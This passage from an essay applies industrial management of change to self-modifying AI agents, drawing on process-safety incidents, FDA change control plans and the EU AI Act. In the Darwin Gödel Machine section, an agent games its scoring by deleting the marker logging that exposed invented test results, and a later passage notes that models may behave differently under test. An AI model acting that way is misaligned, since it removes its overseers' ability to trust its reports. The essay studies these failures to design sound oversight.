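Any change to the agent may invalidate the earlier trials, because they tested a version that is no longer running. The old results still count if the developer can show that the change does not affect the spending check, as an engineer can for a separate module. The developer cannot show this for a weight update, so the trials have to start over.

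Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass. A version exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing, so if an agent proposes 100 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* with an error budget for the whole series of changes. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below 5 percent if the *k*th test is allowed an error of 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)), because these allowances never add up to more than 0.05. With this budget, the parts agent would need 3,688 trials without a failure for its first version, 7,693 for its tenth and 12,210 for its hundredth.

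Wu and colleagues show why a budget matters with a program that repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. When the program adopted every adjustment that looked better on eight sample problems, it adopted at least one that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. Their guarantee depends on collecting new evidence for each candidate after fixing its final form, and on keeping the testing program where the candidate cannot change it. The guarantee covers only the measure the developer has chosen.

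### When the conditions change

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that future orders will resemble them. Test orders are often not independent. If a developer generates 2,995 orders by changing the prices and part names in 30 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

The second assumption fails if an adversary can change the mix of orders the agent receives. Suppose the agent skips the question half the time when a supplier's email describes a price as "pre-approved," and never otherwise. If 1 order in 10,000 contains that phrase, the agent fails once in 20,000 orders. It will probably pass the 2,995 trials, and that result would be correct, since its failure rate is far below the limit. Then a supplier notices the effect and puts the phrase in every email. The failure rate on that supplier's orders rises to one in two, with no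 change to the agent. The trials measured the failure rate only on the earlier mix of orders.

This could happen without bad faith, for example if the plant starts buying from a country where suppliers write in another language, or if prices rise until most orders exceed $5,000. The developer can reweight the old results if only the proportions of each kind of order have changed, but not if the new mix includes kinds that nobody tested.

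The agent might also behave differently during a test. A pressure transmitter responds to a test pressure as it would to a real one, but a language model receives the test as text, and details such as an implausible supplier's name may reveal that no real money is involved. If the model's behavior depends on such details, more trials of the same kind won't show how it behaves outside a test.

### Proof instead of trials

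A mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case that its assumptions describe. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine searches for such proofs while it works. A proof must establish that making the change now is better, by a measure of success fixed at the start, than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.

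The question-and-answer text *Goedel Machines* explains how requiring a proof before each rewrite prevents later changes from doing damage. The proof must show that the rewrite is good for all the further rewrites it affects, which rules out any change that would lead to a bad successor. The drawback is that the machine also ignores improvements whose benefit can be neither proved nor disproved.

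The calculation that ruled out a 10-second delay for the vessel was a small proof of this kind, based on a simple model of how the pressure rises. According to Wu and colleagues, the practical difficulty is obtaining such a model, and then a proof, for a complex learning system. Even a valid proof covers only what the measure of success includes. For example, a Gödel machine that maximized savings on spare parts could prove that removing the $5,000 check was an improvement.

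### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying system that evaluates changes with benchmarks instead of proof. The system begins with one coding agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The underlying model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. In a separate run on a second benchmark, Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

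The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, so the improvement did not come only from fitting one test. But the system does very little regression testing. It keeps any new version that runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. This is reasonable for a search, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a better one, but it would be a poor rule for choosing which version to deploy. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behavior in their agents, which ran in isolated environments.

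Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop the underlying model from sometimes writing out the results of a software test it hadn't run. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the scoring program found those markers in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool without using it. One version reached a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

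Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agent. They report that such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the program, but hiding it was evidently not enough to prevent the gaming. An ordinary comparison of the old and new code would have exposed the missing markers immediately, because they were on a short list of things that no version was supposed to change. Putting the logging code where the agent could not edit it would have been even better.

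In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot change the procedure that selects and stores versions. Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure. Live-SWE-Agent rebuilds its own tools while it works on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That leaves little time to run a regression test before the agent relies on a change.

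The fifth premise holds for a controller with separate functions and for the parts of an agent's scaffold that its developer has built that way, but not for weights. Trials can put an upper bound on how often a particular failure occurs under known conditions, but they cannot show that a weight update changed nothing else.

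## Temporary, accumulated and reversed changes

An edit can pass every test when an engineer loads it and still cause harm a year later, because it has outlasted its purpose or undermines a later edit. By then it may be impossible to undo. MOC can therefore govern self-modifying AI only if a sixth premise holds, that changes do not accumulate unnoticed and people can reverse them.

### Why a change needs an end date

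OSHA's rule requires employers to settle how long a change will last before making it. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, an appendix to the rule, explains that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody sets a time limit and monitors it. OSHA also expects companies to use management of change to return equipment and procedures to their original or designed condition when the time is up.

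The analysis of a temporary change often depends on how long the change will last. Suppose a technician bypasses the vessel's shutdown for eight hours to replace a transmitter, while an operator watches a separate gauge. The new transmitter has the wrong fitting, so the manager extends the bypass by eight hours, and then by another eight. Each extension adds no more risk than the one before, so a manager who judges them separately never has a clear reason to refuse. After a month, the vessel has run 720 hours without its shutdown, and the operator has probably gone back to other work.

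*Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, describes this reasoning in connection with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The death toll was so high because maintenance workers were using temporary trailers close to the unit that exploded. Trailers had stood in that area during maintenance shutdowns for 30 years, and nobody had questioned it.

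### The five-minute bypass at Rotterdam

A time limit built into the controller is harder to extend than one on a form, but people can still avoid it. On 21 August 2017 a furnace caught fire at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam. Liquid flowing through the furnace's tubes carried the heat away, and an interlock was meant to shut off the burners if the flow fell too low. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that the company had recognized several years earlier that bypassing this interlock was dangerous. It had programmed the safety system to end a bypass after five minutes at low flow, but had left older bypass switches without timers on the equipment. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they routinely used the old switches and skipped the company's bypass procedure.

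*Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023), from the Dutch prosecution service, describes the sequence of events. A pump failed and the furnaces shut down automatically. Staff restarted one furnace without first checking and starting its pump, so nothing flowed through the tubes, and they overheated and tore. More than 109 tonnes of liquid escaped, most of which burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

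The two engineering institutions draw different lessons. In a summary, IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends removing such a trip only for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient that is. AIChE accepts that operators occasionally need a bypass to start a unit, and recommends a timer long enough for the job. The second approach seems more realistic, provided nobody can get around the timer. After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the limit and found that five minutes was enough. They could have done this years earlier if the operators had asked for a longer limit through MOC. The refinery also changed all its untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

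The developer of the plant's parts-ordering agent could likewise let it order valves without approval for one week, after which software ends the permission. But if the agent has stored the note "valve orders do not need approval", it may go on acting as if the permission still applied, so the note needs an expiry date too.

### Three safe edits to the vessel

Goff and colleagues define creeping change as an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed and that no hazard study has covered. On Britain's Nimrod military aircraft, for example, fuel leaks increased fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, and nobody analyzed the trend. In 2006, fuel from a leak or overflow caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the explosion killed 14 people. Changes that have each been through MOC can also interact, as the vessel's larger feed valve and 3-second delay did.

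Suppose the vessel's hazard analysis includes a slow fault, in which the feed valve sticks slightly too far open and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per minute. An alarm sounds at 12 bar and the shutdown acts at 14, so operators have 20 minutes to close another valve by hand. The analysis assumes that they need 10 minutes, and counts on them to stop nine in ten of these slow rises. Over one summer, three engineers make live edits:

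- The first raises the alarm limit from 12 bar to 12.4, because harmless peaks keep setting it off.
- The second makes the alarm wait until the pressure has been above its limit for 4 minutes, to ignore a surge after cleaning.
- The third lowers the shutdown's trip pressure from 14 bar to 13.6, for extra margin against bursting.

| Edits in place | Time between alarm and shutdown |
|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes |
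| Any one | 16 minutes |
| Any two | 12 minutes |
| All three | 8 minutes |

Any one or two of the edits would be safe, and lowering the trip pressure even looked like a safety improvement. With all three, the operators have (13.6 − 12.4) / 0.1 − 4 = 8 minutes, which is less than they need. Up to ten times as many slow pressure rises would then reach the shutdown, and because the shutdown is no more reliable than before, bursts from this cause would be up to ten times as likely.

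The 10-minute assumption appears only in the hazard analysis and nobody edited it, so comparing versions of the program would not reveal the problem. A reviewer would be more likely to catch the third edit if the owner recorded the spare time as a budget. The vessel starts with 10 minutes to spare and each edit uses 4, so the third edit brings the total to 12 minutes and exceeds the budget.

### Checks at fixed intervals

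Companies also have to review the whole process periodically, even when nobody has proposed a change. The first three intervals in the table come from OSHA, and the last check comes from IEC 61511.

| Check | Interval | What it could find at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that operating procedures are current | Every year | A procedure that still gives the old alarm limit |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years | An edit with no approval or an incomplete record |
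| Revalidating the hazard analysis | At least every five years | Operators have 8 minutes and need 10 |
| Assessing the safety system's actual performance | Periodically, once the owner has operating experience | Slow rises reach the shutdown more often than the design assumed |

An audit could find nothing wrong with the three edits, because each complied with the procedure. The team should find the problem during the hazard revalidation if it repeats the calculation, but by then the vessel may have run for almost five years.

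Assessing performance might give an earlier warning. IEC explains in its technical report that a safety system designed with sound data can still fall short later, as the process, its operation and its maintenance change. Owners therefore have to collect performance data, compare them periodically with the hazard assessment and the safety requirements, and correct any deviations. exida, a functional safety consultancy, lists this as the fourth of five assessment stages. This stage is mandatory, as is the third, which takes place just before startup. However, data on rare events accumulate slowly. If the valve sticks once in ten years, the owner may not see a slow rise in that rate before the next assessment.

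Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the energy company E.ON have developed a review for creeping change. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which staff use keywords to recall what has changed over the past five years. One example is a heat detector that staff had moved further from a boiler because normal operation kept triggering it. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, but nobody had shown that the detector would still detect a fire from there.

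The workshop normally drops any change that went through MOC, on the assumption that MOC dealt with its risks. This rule would have excluded the three edits to the vessel. Holroyd and colleagues make an exception in another example, a heat-recovery boiler whose many changes had all been through MOC. They conclude that the company should revalidate the boiler's hazard study to include all the changes together. Companies should probably do the same wherever changes are concentrated in one system.

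Goff and colleagues also recommend that periodic checks be done by reviewers who do not know the installation, since its own staff may have come to accept its faults as normal. At the Williams plant in Geismar, a vessel isolated from its pressure relief device ruptured and killed two workers. Investigators found weaknesses in the plant's MOC, pre-startup reviews and hazard analysis. ISHN, a trade magazine, attributed the accident to a dozen years of such failures, long enough for two five-year revalidations.

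Revalidating the hazard analysis every five years would be far too infrequent for an agent that changes itself. A plant that makes 50 live edits a year makes 250 between revalidations, and an agent that changes itself 100 times a day makes that many in two and a half days.

### Five layers of change in an agent

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, and uses the term "compositional drift" for reasonable updates that add up to behavior nobody authorized. The paper divides an agent into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities, and post-training alignment shapes its habits and refusals. The self-narrative is a file that sets out the agent's character and role, which the agent may be able to edit. Memory is what the agent stores from earlier work. The last layer is any weight change that results from the agent's own behavior.

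Tallam argues that a layer is harder to govern if it changes quickly, strongly affects other layers, is hard to reverse and is hard to inspect. With each property on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is:

governance load = speed × coupling × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

The 0.05 keeps the result finite when visibility is close to zero.

| Layer | Speed | Coupling | Reversibility | Visibility | Load |
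|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-narrative changes fastest but has the lowest load, because a person can read it and restore it. Tallam chose the values as illustrations, and the ranking depends on them. If the visibility of weight changes were 0.30 instead of 0.15, their load would fall to 0.51, below that of memory. The formula is more useful as a list of questions to ask about each layer than as a measurement.

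Tallam also recommends comparing an agent's behavior with a fixed baseline, because reviewers who look at edits one at a time can miss drift. Suppose a gate accepts any change that lowers a score by less than 0.05 from the previous version. Ten changes that each lower it by 0.04 would all pass, and the score would fall by 0.4. If the gate instead compared each version with the one a person originally approved, it would reject the second change. Retesting the accumulated changes together also matters, because in one run of the Self-Healing Harness the benefit became a loss as more rules were added.

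### Restoring an agent's self-description

Tallam tested whether undoing a visible change restores an agent's earlier behavior. Instructions in the agent's self-description to be careful and open about uncertainty were replaced with instructions to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. With this edit in place, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted fast, confident answers, and could store them in memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memories.

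OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
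| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0 points with the edit and fell to 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the increase that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is weak evidence that the edit had a lasting effect. One of the stored messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent whose description had never been edited might have given the same quick answers after receiving that message. Tallam did not test this. The experiment also used one family of models, five questions and another model as judge.

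A second experiment dealt with some of these problems. Tallam collected 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and supplied 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memory. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the original agent's answer, instead of using a judge. After the restoration, this distance averaged 78 percent of its earlier value for OpenAI's model and 80 percent for Anthropic's.

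But almost any change to the input might produce such distances. For OpenAI's model, editing the description alone moved the answers by 0.153, and restoring it while keeping the memories left them 0.149 away. The original agent's distance was zero only because Tallam compared each of its answers with itself, so the experiment does not show how much two answers to the same input differ by chance. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to context, and has planned a study of 2,700 answers to do so. *MicroVerse (2026)*, a related simulation in which agents rewrite their own identity documents, also leaves for later testing its hypothesis that sudden and gradual pressure have different lasting effects.

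Both of Tallam's experiments show that restoring one part of an agent leaves the other parts unchanged. These models keep nothing from one request to the next, so if Tallam had also cleared the memory, the input would have been identical to the original. The drift was therefore fully reversible, but only by restoring everything that had changed.

### Undoing a change at a plant

Restoring a program does not restore the plant's physical state. At Bellingham, the computer recovered after a supervisor deleted the new database records, but the pipe had already burst.

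A rollback is itself a change, and can be dangerous if done in the wrong order. The safe version of the longer shutdown delay combined a 10-second timer with a plate that slowed the rise in pressure. To return to the original design, an engineer has to restore the 2-second timer and fitters have to remove the plate. If the engineer goes first, the worst-case peak is 14.46 bar with the plate and 15.15 bar without it. If the fitters go first, the worst-case peak is 17.15 bar until the engineer restores the timer, and the vessel may burst.

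### Undoing a change to an AI agent

Developers can restore an agent's internal state more exactly than engineers can restore a plant, because a saved copy of the weights is identical to the original, while restoring a backup cannot repair a cracked reactor. But the agent's state is spread over several places, and restoring it does not undo changes in the rest of the world.

Suppose a weight update on Monday makes the parts agent stop asking for approval, and the developer restores the old weights on Friday. The restored model still reads that week's notes, including a note that valve orders need no approval. If the developer also restores Monday's memory, the agent loses its record of ordering a transmitter on Tuesday and may order another. Deleting only the bad notes avoids this, but the developer must then know which later notes the agent based on them.

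| What the agent changed | What the developer must save | What restoring it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Every dated version, and which notes the agent read before writing each new one | Decisions that people or other agents based on the notes |
| Scaffold code | Code, libraries, settings, tools, permissions and data formats | Files in a new format, and requests still in progress |
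| Weights | The complete earlier weights, or any removable added weights, with the software that runs them | Memories, copies elsewhere, and models trained on the agent's output |
| A successor's training | The previous model, the training data and code, and intermediate versions | Released copies of the successor, and work it has already done |

In every case the developer also needs a log of the agent's external actions, kept where the agent cannot alter it. After a rollback, the restored agent can use the log to learn what has happened since that version was saved.

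Saving the weights takes the most space. A model with 27 billion weights occupies 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving 100 complete versions a day takes 5.4 terabytes. If the developer restricts updates to a small set of added weights, saving only those takes far less.

Restoring a saved version does not undo actions that have already affected the world. The plant may be able to repair some of the damage by cancelling an order or getting a refund, though under Zhu and Wang's ledger the restored agent does not regain the money its successor spent. A supplier cannot forget a confidential contract it has read, and a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded. The sixth premise can therefore hold for an agent's internal state if the developer saves all of it, but irreversible actions need a check before they happen.

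The developer must also keep old versions for longer than a fault can stay hidden. If the plant makes a purchase above $5,000 only every two months, a developer who deletes versions after 30 days may delete the last good one before the agent first fails to ask for approval.

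## Approving a range of changes in advance

If an agent changes itself 100 times a day, a person who approves each change separately will have little time for anything else. A change envelope could reduce this work. It is a range of future changes that reviewers analyze as a whole and approve in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Later changes within the range need no new approval.

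For example, the vessel's owner could approve any shutdown delay from 1 to 3 seconds and any trip pressure from 13.5 to 14 bar. The peak pressure is highest with the longest delay and the highest trip pressure, at 14 + 0.25 × (3 + 2.6) = 15.40 bar, just under the owner's limit of 15.5. The lowest trip pressure is the worst case for a different hazard, the slow rise that operators have to stop by hand. They would have (13.5 − 12) / 0.1 = 15 minutes to stop it, and they need 10. Both worst cases are acceptable, so every combination within these ranges is too. An engineer can then choose a delay of 2.5 seconds without another impact analysis, but somebody still has to test the edited program.

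The approval also depends on conditions that the range doesn't cover. If fitters install the larger feed valve, the worst-case peak exceeds the owner's limit, so the approval should lapse until somebody recalculates the range.

| Regime | When people decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No change in service | Once, before certification; a new version needs a new certificate | Known faults stay, and the system may no longer suit its surroundings |
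| Approval of every change | Before each change | The work grows with the number of changes |
| Change envelope | Once for the range, and again if the range or its tests change | People must be able to analyze or test the range beforehand |

### Rules against change in service

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard for safety systems, is close to the strict end. Its current edition, from 2010, marks two techniques as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above: dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its tasks among the remaining hardware after a failure, and using AI to correct faults. A company may still use either technique if it justifies the choice and the safety assessor agrees. The vessel's shutdown is a SIL 2 function, so a version that repaired its own program would need such a justification.

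Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with systems that stop learning before they enter service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning does not cover systems that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt.

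Leaving a system unchanged keeps its test results valid for longer, but not forever. If a hospital upgrades the scanners that supply images to its diagnostic software, the same software now receives images unlike those in its tests.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed guidance on change envelopes for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers normally need FDA authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has waived this requirement for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that such a plan is optional.

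FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The summary of the version reissued in August 2025 lists the same three.

**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original's. FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to make them, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA suggests setting limits on how far automatic updates can go.

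The **modification protocol** covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way updates reach users. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. Manufacturers should compare each new version with the previous one, and also with the original so that small losses don't add up. If a version fails, they must record the failure and must not release that version. They may repeat the test only if they find that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which stops them from retesting until a bad version passes.

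In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. This assessment would have shown that the three edits to the vessel were unsafe in combination, even though each was safe on its own.

The plan does not cover unexpected improvements. In the FDA's example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new authorization to market this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized.

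### An update to a lung diagnosis system

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

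In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose diagnoses were already known. The plan required them to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% |
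| Correct for the 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed. For patients with the disease, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. This rules out a 10-point loss but does not establish an improvement.

The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. Judging by the percentages, version 2 was right on eight of these and version 1 on two. So although both averages rose, version 2 was wrong on two patients that version 1 had got right.

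A 10-point margin is generous for a system that detects only 41 percent of cases, since a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds. The 300 patients are also the same ones used in the study that supported version 1's authorization. Reusing them allows a direct comparison, but if Imvaria tests many later versions on the same patients, one may pass because it happens to do well on those patients in particular. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

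### Few manufacturers use these plans

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found a change control plan in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (17 percent). For 2025, the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 out of 295 (10 percent). The share seems to have fallen after the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, though the two groups may have counted differently. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers do not use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

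Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to put the plans into practice. Cost may be another reason, because a manufacturer has to design tests for changes it may never want to make. The ordinary route is also fairly quick for a company that rarely updates its product. The median review time for the most common type of application was 151 days in 2024.

### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

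The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, whose intended purpose affects people's safety or rights. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements, before putting it on the market. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) sets out which changes count as substantial. The table applies this account to software that advises doctors on where to treat stroke patients.

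| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The software starts to make the decision itself | Yes, because its intended purpose has changed |
| Retraining makes it less accurate in a way the provider had not planned for | Yes, if this affects compliance with the Act |
| Retraining stays within a range documented at the first assessment | No |
| A software library gets a new version | Only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |

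The third row is a change envelope. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, documented and included in the first assessment. If an agent invented a new kind of change, the exemption would not cover it, because nobody could have documented it beforehand.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

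### Machines whose behavior evolves

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, deals more directly with safety components that learn, such as a device that uses machine learning to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. If a component like this has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it, rather than the manufacturer alone.

The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The robot arm could learn a faster route to a shelf, but not to stop closer to people. These limits are easier to enforce for a robot arm, which has a defined task and workspace, than for an agent that can email anyone.

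### What users know about an approved change

A change can stay within the approved range and still mislead the people who rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley call this "update opacity", which occurs when expert users cannot explain why a system now gives a different answer to the same input.

In their hypothetical example, emergency doctors have used the stroke software for eight months and know when to trust it. Then the hospitals upgrade their scanners, and the provider retrains the software on newer images. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, but its recommendations for some elderly patients change. Four days later, a doctor who does not know this follows its advice to keep a patient under observation. The patient needed to be transferred instead, and gets worse. The provider can show that the update was within the approved range, and the hospital can show that it trained its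 staff when the software arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Telling doctors about every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose measuring several aspects of the system when it enters service and again after each update. The provider would notify users if the total difference from the original exceeded a threshold. In the stroke example, a short on-screen message would warn that advice for patients over 75 may have changed.

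How useful this rule is depends on what the provider measures. A simple version adds up the differences in each measurement, which for Fibresolve's two percentages gives 3.6 + 1.4 = 5.0 points. With a threshold of 10 points, doctors would not be notified, even though 10 patients in 300 would get a different answer. If an update corrected five mistakes and introduced five similar ones, the total could be zero. The provider should therefore also count how many individual answers changed.

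Measuring change from a fixed starting point also means that once the system has moved past the threshold, every later update triggers a notice, even one that changes almost nothing. Comparing each version with the last one users heard about would avoid this.

FDA already recommends telling users about changes made under a plan and updating the device's labeling. A message at the point of use would also help, because a doctor treating a stroke has no time to read the labeling.

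### A sample envelope for the parts agent

The developer of the plant's parts-ordering agent could write an envelope like this one.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent may reword its instructions for comparing prices and writing to suppliers. |
| Tools | The agent may combine approved functions in new ways and use any supplier on an approved list. |
| Notes | The agent may store facts about parts, prices and deliveries. Each note expires after 30 days. |
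| Outside the envelope | The agent may not write to its weights, permissions, spending check, tests or log. |
| Tests for each new version | The agent asks a person in all of 597 test orders above $5,000. On 400 ordinary orders, it gets at most 2 percentage points fewer right than the version a person approved. |
| Limits | The envelope ends after 20 candidate versions or 30 days. A person then reviews all the changes together. |
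| Stopping conditions | The spending check blocks a payment, three candidates in a row fail, or more than 5 percent of orders are of a kind that the tests do not include. |
| After a stop | Software restores the approved version and its notes, and sends a person a list of open orders. |

The requirement of 597 trials comes from the limit of 20 candidates. To keep the total risk below 5 percent of accepting a version that fails to ask 1 time in 100, the developer can allow each of the 20 candidates a 0.25 percent risk. This requires ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 trials, which rounds up to 597. Candidates that fail must count toward the 20, because each was another chance for a bad version to pass.

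The developer also needs new test orders for each candidate, so that the agent can't adapt to the old ones. An envelope of 20 candidates therefore requires 20 × 597 = 11,940 large test orders. An agent that changed itself 100 times a day would use up the envelope in about five hours.

The envelope works best for tools, because a developer can list the approved functions and suppliers and use ordinary code to block everything else. Instructions are harder to approve in advance. The vessel's owner could check the worst combinations of delay and pressure, but a set of possible wordings has no such extremes. The tests cover only a sample of what a new wording might cause, so the envelope also relies on the spending check. If a rewording leads the agent to conclude that it doesn't need to ask, the check still blocks the payment and stops further changes.

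A harmless rewording can cause update opacity too. Suppose the agent has always warned the supervisor about late deliveries, but its shortened instructions no longer mention them and it stops. The supervisor may take the silence to mean that every part will arrive on time. The developer could prevent this by testing for the warnings, but only after noticing that the supervisor relies on them.

### Weight updates

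A range of changes approved in advance can include new weights, as Fibresolve's does. Version 2 has an entirely new neural network, but the system still only answers yes or no to one medical question, so two percentages measured on patients with known diagnoses cover much of what matters about it.

The parts agent's developer could do the same for a small separate model that predicts delivery times. If an update makes its predictions worse, parts arrive late, but the model cannot send emails or spend money.

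The weights of the main language model affect everything the agent writes. "Retrain on last month's orders and keep the result if it passes the tests" describes a procedure but doesn't limit how the agent may behave afterwards. The 597 orders would not show, for example, whether the retrained agent had started inventing excuses for late deliveries.

Continuous learning makes this worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety evaluations assume users get the same weights that evaluators tested. If the weights keep changing during use, the results describe an earlier version of the model.

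Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. When the assistant refuses a risky request, some users explain that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns that people who object usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. Nobody has attacked it or decided to make it less cautious. Frequent testing would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

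The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's argument is stronger about testing than about regulation. It includes the AI Act among the frameworks that assume a clear line between development and deployment, but the Act provides for systems that keep learning. The FDA is also willing to consider plans for automatic updates. The Act and the FDA both still rely on tests, though, and the results can go out of date. Fixed weights do not prevent this, since an agent can change its behavior by storing notes.

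The initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. This is a change envelope for weights. The measure of drift has to reflect behavior, because a small numerical change in the weights can have a large effect on what the model does. The initiative also proposes monitoring the parts of the network that produce refusals and checking that they survive each update. It acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet.

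If developers train and test a separate copy before release, as Imvaria did with version 2, they have a fixed model to test again, but they still have to work out what to test.

### Changes to the tests

In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for judging which settings are right. The manufacturer then needs a new authorization, even though the plan covered the retraining. Changing a plan generally requires a new authorization too.

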